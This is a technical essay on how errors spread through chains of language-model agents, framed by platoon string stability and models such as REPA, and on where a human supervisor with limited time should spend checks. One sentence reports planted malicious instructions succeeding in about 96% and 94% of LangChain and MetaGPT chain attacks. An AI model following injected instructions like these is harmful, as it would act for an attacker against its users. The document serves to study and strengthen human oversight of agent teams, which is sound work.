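An engineer who knows that a platoon is string stable can add vehicles without testing every new length. With a similar guarantee for agents, the billing manager would know whether a mistake could grow if forty coding agents did the work instead of four. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey the use of language models in control systems and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

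A definition would need a measure of error that means the same thing at every handoff, a gain for each agent, and a limit on the error that holds for a chain of any length. A vehicle platoon has all three. Each vehicle's error is a distance in meters, the transfer function gives the gain, and a gain of at most 1 at every frequency keeps a leader's disturbance from growing.

### A measure that keeps its meaning

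Text often fails this requirement. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, a false cost became a false growth rate and then a false explanation about supply chains. Nobody can say whether the explanation is a larger error than the cost. Counting how often the original figure still appears gives a consistent measure, but it misses the false explanation built on that figure.

Chains that pass on the same kind of number at every step avoid the problem. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, a retailer orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Orders tend to vary more at each step away from the customer, which economists call the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025), a test of language models as inventory managers, measures this effect as the ratio of variability between neighboring stages. That ratio is already a gain, since values above 1 mean amplification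 and values below 1 mean smoothing. If the standard deviation of weekly orders is 10 cases at the retailer, 13 at the wholesaler and 16.9 at the distributor, the gain is 1.3 at each step.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found clear amplification in teams whose agents all ran on the same model, although their orders varied much less than human players' orders did in earlier studies. Sharing information reduced the variation in all four configurations tested, much as a broadcast helps a platoon.

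String stability carries over almost unchanged to stock orders. But *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) points out that an agent may order differently in repeated runs even when demand and stock are the same. A simple ratio does not distinguish this new variation from amplification of existing variation.

### A gain for each agent

Even with a consistent unit, a gain above 1 isn't necessarily a fault. If a billing agent multiplies a monthly charge by 12 to get the yearly charge, a $40 overcharge becomes $480, even though the agent made no mistake. Measuring the error as a percentage solves the problem here, but not in every task.

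An experiment in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* shows how hard it is to separate agents' errors from correct arithmetic. Agents updated a number 12 times by fixed rules, which multiplied it by 1.25 in some cases and by 0.75 in others. Changing the starting number by 15 moved the final number by an average of 238 in a chain, 247 in a mesh and 444 in a star. Part of this movement is correct, because agents that followed the rules perfectly would also reach a different result from a different start.

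If every agent answers the same question, researchers can record whether each answer is right. Barrak uses two rates for each agent. "Repair" is how often it corrects a wrong answer from an earlier agent, and "harm" is how often it replaces a right one with a wrong one. A single gain would not distinguish a careful agent from one that changes everything it receives.

### A limit for any length

Repair and harm rates can provide a limit. Suppose each agent repairs 20% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 5% of the right ones. If p is the chance that it receives a wrong answer, the chance that it passes one on is:

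new p = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

If the first answer is right, p rises to 5%, 8.8% and 11.6% over the next three agents, and eventually levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. If the first answer is wrong, p falls toward the same 20%. After a thousand agents, p would still be about 20%, provided the two rates stayed the same.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives a failure probability of up to 1 − (1 − V)^d for a chain of d agents that fail independently with probability V and never compensate for one another. This bound approaches 1 as the chain gets longer. With V at 5%, it is 40% for ten agents and 92% for fifty. Maloyan doesn't claim that the formula always holds, since real agents may correct each other or fail together.

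A leader error is the hard case, because agents that judge their answers by the mistaken order may have a repair rate close to zero. If so, a longer chain doesn't help correct the error.

Measurements on short chains can't show what happens in long ones. In Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment, the error score fell by an average of 0.072 per handoff over 750 handoffs, but no chain had more than three agents. If the score kept falling by that amount, an initial score of 0.42 would reach zero by the sixth handoff. If each agent instead removed a fixed share of the error, the score would keep falling but never reach zero. It could also stop falling once the agents had corrected everything they could check.

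### REPA

REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), the model in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, comes closest to defining a gain for agents that exchange ordinary text. The researchers first gave the same question to the same team twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model then scored how far each agent's input and output had changed between the two runs, from 0 to 1 for each of four kinds of error: factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.

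From these scores, the researchers fitted two tables of numbers for each agent. The table A predicts how the planted error and the changes in earlier agents' messages combine in the agent's input. The table M predicts how the agent responds:

change in input = A × (planted error and changes in incoming messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

If a chain has three agents and only one kind of error, and A is 0.9 and M is 0.8 for every agent, then each agent passes on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the change it receives. A change of 0.5 at the source becomes 0.36 after the first agent, 0.26 after the second and 0.19 after the third. With the full tables, one kind of error can also turn into another, for example when a false fact in the input leads to an irrelevant answer.

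In a workflow with branches, REPA multiplies the tables along each path from the source to the final answer and adds up the results. If W is the combined table that carries changes from one agent's output to the next agent's output, the sum is:

I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

In this sum, the term I stands for an agent's own output before any handoff, each further power of W covers one more handoff, and L is the number of handoffs on the longest path. If agents talk in a loop for a fixed number of rounds, REPA treats every turn as a separate agent, so the sum still has finitely many terms.

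### How well REPA predicts

The researchers then tested the fitted tables on new questions. REPA predicted the final change using only the change at the source and the structure of the workflow, without the intermediate messages. They compared it with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the source in one step. The rank correlation between predicted and measured responses, where 1 means a perfect ranking, averaged 0.84 for REPA and 0.47 for direct regression. Following the error from agent to agent therefore improved predictions of which conditions make a team most sensitive to errors.

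But string stability depends on whether a gain is above or below 1, which a good ranking can't establish. REPA's predictions of the size of the change were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24, depending on the model, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Small mistakes in estimating a gain matter a great deal in a long chain, because over twenty agents a gain of 0.95 shrinks an error to 0.36 of its original size, while a gain of 1.05 makes it 2.65 times as large.

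The accuracy of the predictions also varied by subject. In tests on ten sets of questions, the average error was 0.02 for questions about DNA but 0.39 for questions about photosynthesis, even though the photosynthesis predictions had a rank correlation of 0.82.

The scores have weaknesses. For the main predictions, the model that scored the changes was given a description of the planted error and instructed not to treat it as evidence. The researchers later checked how well different scoring models agreed, but they used a different procedure and say this check doesn't validate the earlier scores. All the agents also ran on Qwen models.

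The paper also used REPA to choose which one agent would receive retrieved passages relevant to each question. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams with no retrieved passages, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. Much of this gain may come from having the passages rather than from where they were placed. A better test of placement is to compare REPA's choice with giving the same passages to the agents at the start of the workflow. REPA's choice was more accurate on all three models and used less text. These runs had no planted errors, so they show that REPA can find a useful place for evidence but not that it can stop a leader's mistake.

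The paper says its calculation "requires no infinite-horizon stability assumption". This makes the model easier to apply, because a workflow with a fixed number of steps always has a finite sum. It also means REPA gives no limit for a longer workflow. An engineer can reuse one follower's gain for a hundred identical followers, but a new agent may have a different role and information, so researchers would have to measure its gain first.

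### Proofs and measurements in other models

REPA's formula for combining the tables is a mathematical identity, but the numbers in the tables are estimates. The paper also proves how errors in the estimates add up to an error in the final prediction. It doesn't prove that these errors are small or that agents respond linearly.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) proves a similar result about paths for systems with linear responses and normally distributed noise. To find how much of a bias reaches a later module, one multiplies the effects along each path and adds the products. If one path carries 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the bias and another carries −0.4, the two cancel. REPA can't represent this cancellation because the numbers in its tables are never negative, although in a real team one agent's mistake may offset another's.

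Other models cover agents that talk for many rounds. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) multiplies the agents' error scores by the same matrix every round, so errors build up if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. This threshold follows mathematically from the assumption that errors spread this way. *Contagion Networks* (2026) uses a similar equation for preferences that spread as agents evaluate one another, but its threshold seems wrong because it counts any value above 0 as amplification, although at 0.5 its own equation would halve a disturbance every round.

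*Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single language model that reasons in steps. It assumes that each step multiplies the existing error by ρ and adds new random error. Suppose each step adds 0.01 to the variance of the error (its average squared size) and the answer becomes unusable when the variance reaches 1. With ρ = 1.1, this takes about 16 steps. With ρ = 1, it takes 100. With ρ = 0.9, the variance never rises above about 0.05, so the reasoning could continue indefinitely, which would be the counterpart of a string-stable line. The paper considers values above 1 typical of complex tasks, but it doesn't measure ρ directly. It estimates how fast errors build up from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text.

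### Why a one-way chain can pass the wrong test

A growth condition designed for loops can miss error growth in a chain. The condition in *From Spark to Fire* predicts growth when βρ(A) > δ, where β is the adoption probability, δ is the recovery rate, A is the matrix of which agents receive messages from which others, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius.

*A Continuous Multi-Component Measure of Directed Acyclicity (DAG-ness)* (2026) explains why ρ(A), the spectral radius, is zero in a one-way chain. The entries of Aᵏ count the routes with k handoffs. Five agents in a row have no route with five handoffs, so A⁵ is zero, and ρ(A) must be zero too. But A⁴ isn't zero, because one route has four handoffs, and an error can follow it from the first agent to the last.

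Suppose β is 0.9 and δ is 0.1. Since βρ(A) is zero, the condition predicts no growth. Now give the first agent a 0.1% chance of holding a false claim, and the others no chance at the start. Under the paper's approximate rule for small probabilities, the last agent's chance after t rounds is:

0.1% × 0.9ᵗ × t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3)/24

After ten rounds this is about 7%, or 73 times the first agent's original chance. The chances eventually fall toward zero, as the condition correctly predicts, because the agents drop the claim and nothing reintroduces it. But the team may have delivered its work by then. *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series* (2026) shows the same effect in a system with two variables, where the eigenvalues determine the long-run decay but not whether there is temporary growth first.

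The method for platoons asks instead how an error changes from one agent to the next. Add up each agent's chance of holding the claim over all the rounds, and call the result its total. In the approximate rule, an agent keeps a share 1 − δ of its own chance each round and adds β times the chance of the agent before it. For every agent after the first, this gives:

total = (1 − δ) × total + β × (previous agent's total)

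total = (β/δ) × (previous agent's total)

The gain per agent is therefore β/δ, which is 9 in the example. An oscillating input never produces a larger gain, so under this rule the chain is string stable exactly when β is no greater than δ. String stability detects the growth along the line that the spectral radius misses. For the random codeword in the paper's chain test, the fitted values give a ratio of 184. The approximate rule breaks down long before an error could grow that much, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the ratio correctly indicates that the codeword would spread.

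The paper's attack tests also show that a one-way structure gives little protection. Attacks that planted malicious instructions succeeded about 96% of the time in LangChain's chain and 94% in MetaGPT's.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* found a related mismatch, which it calls the "stability paradox". Its measure based on the spectral radius was 1 for the chain and 10 for the star and the mesh, so the chain should have been the most stable. But the chain's errors added up to 2,094 over the 12 steps, compared with 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star.

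The paper's explanation is that the spectral radius ignores the agents' own small errors, which the star and the mesh average out. This is probably incomplete. The rules keep the correct number between about 34 and 116 once it is in that range, but the chain was off by an average of about 175 per step. At least some of the errors must have been large, perhaps because an agent applied the wrong rule.

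### Damping and obedience

A following vehicle in a platoon can safely damp every brief movement of its leader because it doesn't need to copy them, and time headway still lets it follow lasting changes. A written order has no feature like duration that an agent could use to distinguish a slip from a deliberate decision.

Agents that treat every order with caution weaken right and wrong orders alike. If each handoff preserves 90% of an order's force, about 35% remains after ten handoffs, which helps only if the order was wrong. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how requirements weaken at handoffs in simulated company workflows. A chain that turned "must bill in Canadian dollars" into "consider billing in Canadian dollars" would look well damped, but it would have lost a correct instruction.

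Copying every instruction exactly doesn't solve the problem either. If every agent repeats "US dollars", the error has a gain of 1 and never grows, so the chain meets the definition of string stability while every invoice is wrong. A platoon can tolerate a gain of 1 when the leader's speed varies by 1 km/h, because the last vehicle's speed also varies by only 1 km/h. But a single uncorrected copy of a wrong order may do all the damage. String stability is therefore too weak a standard for a leader's mistakes, even where it can be defined.

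An agent that sees only the order can't pass on right orders at full strength while damping wrong ones if both look equally plausible. To tell them apart, it needs information from another source, such as a contract, a test result or background knowledge.

Independent information can also mislead an agent into rejecting a correct order, and these errors accumulate along the chain. If each of ten agents wrongly changes 2% of the correct orders it receives, and no later agent restores them, about 18% of the correct orders will be lost by the end. A vehicle that smooths out a harmless movement of its leader does no comparable damage.

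The same ambiguity affects experiments with paired runs. Suppose researchers run the billing job once with an order to use Canadian dollars and once with an order to use US dollars. Obedient agents should produce different invoices, so REPA would measure a large response. A small response would mean the agents resisted the change, which is good if the change was an error and bad if it was a decision. The researchers can tell an error from a decision because they planted the error and have reference answers, but a manager running the job for the first time has no planted error or reference answers to go by.

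### The case for the comparison and the case against it

The comparison works best where agents pass on numbers that keep the same meaning. A company whose agents order stock could measure the gain at each stage and require it to stay at or below 1, as an engineer would for a platoon. In other chains, platoon theory still helps designers distinguish one disturbance at the front from small errors that every agent adds, and errors that grow along a line from errors that grow around a loop. REPA's rankings suggest that measuring agents one at a time can predict a good deal about how the whole team will respond.

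The existing theory can also be used without claiming that the language model itself is stable. Du and Chan propose that a language model should only set goals and limits, while a fast conventional controller acts on them. They treat a hallucination as a disturbance that is unlikely to exceed a certain size. If the controller can tolerate disturbances of that size, the whole system should stay within bounds. They call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions would have to be proved for each design. In a platoon, such a controller could prevent a collision when the language model suddenly chose the wrong speed, but the vehicles would still end up driving at that speed.

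One objection to the comparison is that it assumes a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large, whereas agents may respond less to a larger error. A cost figure that is slightly too high may pass through the whole chain, while an agent would probably reject one a hundred times too high. An agent can also switch abruptly from a right answer to a wrong one, as in Bu and colleagues' planted-error tests, which leaves no small deviation for the next agent to damp. And an error in text may have no natural size. Changing "archive the old invoices" to "delete the old invoices" alters one word, but it could do more harm than rewriting a whole page.

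A vehicle's gain comes from its controller and mechanics, regardless of why the leader braked, but an agent's gain depends on the particular mistake and on what the agent can check. A gain measured with one kind of mistake therefore applies to that kind, and it may not predict much about how the agent will handle the next order the manager gets wrong.

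## Where should one supervisor spend a limited number of checks?

A supervisor can't rely on agents to limit the effects of the supervisor's own mistakes, so someone has to look for them. A supervisor with an hour for review can't read everything, and some checks prevent far more damage than others. A check's value depends on how far an error would spread, how hard it would be to fix later, and whether the supervisor has anything to compare the work with.

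### One hour of review

Suppose the billing manager's plan goes to four chains of agents that work in parallel. The plan has a 10% chance of being wrong, which would spoil the work of all four. Each chain also has a 20% chance of making its own mistake, and half of these mistakes happen before the midpoint. Repairing each affected chain takes 10 hours if customers find the mistake, 5 if the manager finds it in the final output and 2 if the manager finds it halfway. Correcting the plan before work starts requires no repair time.

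A check takes 20 minutes, so the manager can make three. With the contracts open alongside, each check catches 80% of the errors in whatever the manager reads, though a manager who misses a mistake in the plan once will keep missing it. With no checks, the expected repair time is:

0.1 × 40 + 4 × 0.2 × 10 = 12 hours

Reading the plan saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.2 hours. Reading one final output saves 0.2 × 0.8 × (10 − 5) = 0.8 hours by catching that chain's own mistakes, and may also reveal an error in the plan. The table compares three ways to use the hour.

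| Use of the hour | Repairs due to the plan (hours) | Repairs due to the chains (hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 4.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Plan, then two final outputs | 0.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Three chains at the midpoint | 1.4 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Three final outputs | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.0 |

Starting with the plan is slightly better here than the alternatives. If the plan were wrong only 5% of the time, all three options would be equally good, and below that, checking the final outputs would be best. The plan matters more as the team grows. With 40 chains working from one plan, reading the plan is better than reading a third final output once the plan's chance of containing a mistake exceeds 0.5%.

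The ranking reverses if the manager believes the contracts are in US dollars and doesn't open them. No check then reveals the mistake in the plan, and the totals are 10.4 hours for checking the plan first, 10.1 for checking at the midpoint and 9.6 for checking the final outputs.

### How well people read plans and results

A catch rate of 80% may be much too high. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an assistant that planned and then carried out everyday tasks, such as payments and travel bookings. Three of the six plans were flawed. Among people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. People who could edit them slightly improved one flawed plan, but lowered the average quality of the three good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale.

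In the billing example, a supervisor reading the plan would have to catch at least 60% of its errors to match the benefit of reading three final outputs. The participants were online workers with no stake in the tasks beyond a small bonus, so a manager who knows the business should catch more than they did, but perhaps not 60%.

Letting people intervene while the agent worked helped with one task, in which the plan was right but the agent tended to book an unsuitable itinerary. The success rate was 3% to 6% when the agent worked alone and 22% to 23% when people could intervene, though most people still missed the mistake.

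*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors even when they could read an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

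Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would expose a fault. The billing manager would probably learn more by comparing one invoice with its contract than by rerunning the agents' tests.

### What extra agents can and can't do

A manager who is short of time could have several agents do the same job and accept the majority's answer. If five agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least three are wrong is:

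10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

This is less than a tenth of a single agent's error rate. But if all five follow the same order, and that order is wrong 5% of the time, the total chance of failure is:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%

Nine agents would lower the error rate to 5.1%, and no number of agents could lower it below 5%. With five agents, a single check that caught half of the wrong orders would lower it to 3.3%.

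Agents also make many of the same mistakes when the order is right. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of k judges is worth about this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, so a manager who skipped review of unanimous decisions would have missed 29 errors.

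Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people because a majority of 100 human annotators defined the right answers. Kohli also draws each person's label separately from a common pool, so the estimate can't reflect any influence people have on one another.

Correlated errors also appear in other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Asking one model the same question repeatedly also produces correlated errors. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes, and assigning a different reasoning strategy to each attempt didn't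 solve the problem.

### Learning where a supervisor would look

Robotics researchers have tried to aim a supervisor's attention automatically. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, watched which of four robots a person chose to control, then used those choices to direct the person's attention among 12. Their model gives each robot a score φ for how much it would benefit from help, and assumes that the person chooses robot i with probability:

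e^φᵢ / (sum of e^φ over all the robots)

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the person chooses them about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8% of the time. The model learns the scores that best explain the choices. Because it compares robots, it doesn't treat an ignored robot as one that was doing well, since another may have needed help more. In a simulation, it matched the supervisor's true priorities 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a simpler model that scored each robot separately.

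Twelve people guided 12 simulated robots past hazards. The team performed significantly better when software regularly switched the person to the robot with the highest score. In a pilot study, merely highlighting that robot had confused people. Assisted participants also felt more successful, but that difference was no longer significant once they had seen their scores.

Swamy and colleagues assume that each robot's score is independent of the others, which doesn't fit agents that use one another's work. Their model also can only reproduce the supervisor's priorities. If a billing manager never checks the currency, a model trained on the manager's choices won't recommend checking it.

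Hoque and colleagues rank robots by their condition. After the early training period, stuck robots come first, then robots whose control software is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck. A supervisor must stay with a robot for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. The rule produced large gains in simulations where software played the supervisors, but only a small advantage in a test with two people and four real robot arms. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions, which makes the software uncertain when it doesn't need help.

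The equations also assume that supervisors know the state of every robot and can switch between robots instantly. Even if both assumptions held, ranking agents by uncertainty would probably miss the billing agents, because nothing in their instructions gives them a reason to doubt the currency.

### Estimating risk from the agents' messages

Messages between agents may be a better warning of error than one agent's uncertainty. In *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) estimate each agent's chance of error from its own output and the messages it received. Their method allows for a receiver that corrects a mistake, whereas earlier methods assumed that a riskier sender could only make the receiver riskier.

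The method starts with an agent's own log-odds of error, the logarithm of the chance that it is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. For each incoming message, a trained model produces two adjustments, a for a sender that was right and b for a sender that was wrong. If r is the sender's estimated risk, the method adds:

(1 − r) × a + r × b

Suppose the receiver's own log-odds are −1, which is a risk of 27%, and a = −1 and b = 2. If the sender's risk is 60%, the adjustment is 0.8 and the receiver's risk rises to 45%. If the sender's risk is 10%, the adjustment is −0.7 and the receiver's risk falls to 15%. The calculation is then repeated for the next agent, so an early risk can affect later estimates.

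The researchers measured how often the method ranked a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one. Guessing would score 50%. Across three team structures, the method averaged about 5 percentage points higher than one that read only the final agent's text. In chains, it averaged 65.5%, and 2.4 points of that came from tracking risk back beyond the previous agent. The method scored close to chance for the smallest model on medical questions.

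The billing manager could use a ranking of this quality to choose which final outputs to read. If exactly one of four outputs is wrong, reading two at random finds it half the time. Reading the two with the highest estimated risk would find it about 68% of the time, if the risk scores follow bell curves.

The method works only after the agents have finished, so it can't stop an error midway. Training it requires answers already marked right or wrong, and Ganguly and colleagues tested it on question answering with teams of four small Qwen3 models. Agents that consistently follow a mistaken order might also show few of the conflicts that raise their estimated risk.

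### Team size and the stage to review

The fan-out formula estimates how many machines one person has time for. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, asks how many are worth having when monitoring is costly. In the model, an owner pays agents according to a noisy measure of their joint output, and a supervisor can pay to make the measure more precise. The noise grows faster than the team. If its variance grows with the square of the team's size, the most profitable size is proportional to:

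1 / (σ² × k)

Here σ² is the basic level of noise and k is the cost of supervision. If eight agents are best at first, four are best if k doubles, and 16 if k halves. Ray proves that the direction of these effects holds more generally: noisier measurements or a higher k call for a smaller team, and a better supervisor can manage a larger one.

The model is purely theoretical. It assumes identical agents that dislike variable rewards, and its supervisor is also an AI agent. The noise is random, and monitoring measures the agents' effort without correcting their mistakes, so agents that worked hard on a wrong order would score well. The model is a reason to use fewer agents when their work is hard to judge, but the billing manager can't get a specific number from it.

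Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, asks which stage of a job a person should review. A case succeeds only if all three of its stages are right, and a specialist can review one stage of one case at a time. If the AI at that stage is wrong with probability e, and the specialist corrects an error with probability h, the immediate value of a check is:

e × h × (chance that the other two stages are right)

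At the start, a check adds 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6² ≈ 0.06 completed cases, less than the 0.08 it uses up. Correcting one stage achieves little when another is likely to fail. If the other stages were each right 90% of the time, the same check would add 0.13.

Early reviews are still worthwhile in this model because the specialist and the AI both learn from them. The simple rule of reviewing the stage with the least accurate AI, and breaking ties in favor of the better specialist, came very close to the best possible result and produced about 11% more than choosing stages at random. When Heydari switched off both kinds of learning, adapting to results had no advantage over the best fixed schedule.

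Errors in this model don't pass from one stage to the next, so the rule ignores the main reason for reading a plan early.

### Deciding what can skip review

A manager can also save time by releasing some work unread. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) describes a method in which experts judge a sample of answers, and their judgments determine how sure an automatic checker must be before an answer can skip review. On financial questions, the share released without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts judged more answers, which still left people to handle about three-quarters of the work. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. The method's limit on errors depends on the experts' judgments, so it doesn't protect against a false fact that the experts and the agents both rely on.

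An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how much review it needs. *READY or Not* (2026) compared 16 agent systems on 750 cases. Wang and colleagues report that two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach 76% reliability. A manager with limited time may do better with an agent whose mistakes are easier to spot than with one that makes slightly fewer mistakes.

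### False alarms, delay and tired reviewers

The more actions a supervisor has to approve, the less time there is for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safety filters, one that sends a person five actions a day to approve and one that sends 500. In an hour, the person could spend 12 minutes on each of the five but only about 7 seconds on each of the 500. The paper argues that after 300 harmless actions, the person is likely to approve whatever comes next. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies a similar limit to agents' questions by giving agents a fixed budget of interruptions.

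Some evidence suggests that reviewers relax over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied reviewers of code written by AI agents and found that as approval rose, comments fell by 28%. The paper favors habit as the explanation, arguing that reviewers with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That argument is weak, since someone with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly inspect its work less. The paper itself doesn't rule out justified trust.

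*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also suggests adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A small test gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Checking planted errors also takes some of the reviewers' attention away from real requests.

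Making the four billing chains wait until the manager has read the plan delays the work but can prevent repairs. An error caught before they start takes no time to repair, compared with 8 hours if it is found at the midpoint. With a 10% chance of an error and an 80% chance of catching it, waiting saves an average of 0.64 hours of repairs. A 20-minute pause is worthwhile if leaving the agents idle does less harm than that much repair work.

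### When a second person helps more than another check

A second person is most useful when the manager can't see the mistake. In the earlier example, the manager mistakenly believes that the contracts are in US dollars. If the manager spends the whole hour checking three final outputs, an expected 9.6 hours of repairs remain. If a colleague from finance who has worked with the contracts instead spends 20 minutes of that hour on the plan and catches 60% of its errors, and the manager uses the other 40 minutes to check two final outputs, the expected repairs fall to 12 − 2.4 − 1.6 = 8 hours. If waiting for the colleague would take more time than the 1.6 hours saved, the manager should go ahead alone.

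The colleague is useful because they have independent information. Someone who knows only what the manager has said would probably approve the same mistake, so it may help to ask the colleague which currency the customers use before sharing the plan. An automated check is better when the information is already in a file. A program that compares the currency on every invoice with the contract could catch the error in seconds.

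For finding omissions and wrong goals, 20 minutes with someone who knows the customers may be more useful than another automated check. A program can't look up facts nobody has written down, such as which older customers pay once a year, and the contracts can't show whether the company intends to change currency.

Not every job needs a second person. Heydari describes a breast-screening trial in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and also helped them detect cancer. This approach reduced the reading workload by 44.3% compared with having two radiologists read every scan, with a similar cancer detection rate. Because the AI did both, the trial doesn't show how much of the result came from choosing where to use the second reader. A manager could similarly ask a colleague to read only the plans that many agents will follow or whose effects would be hard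 to undo.
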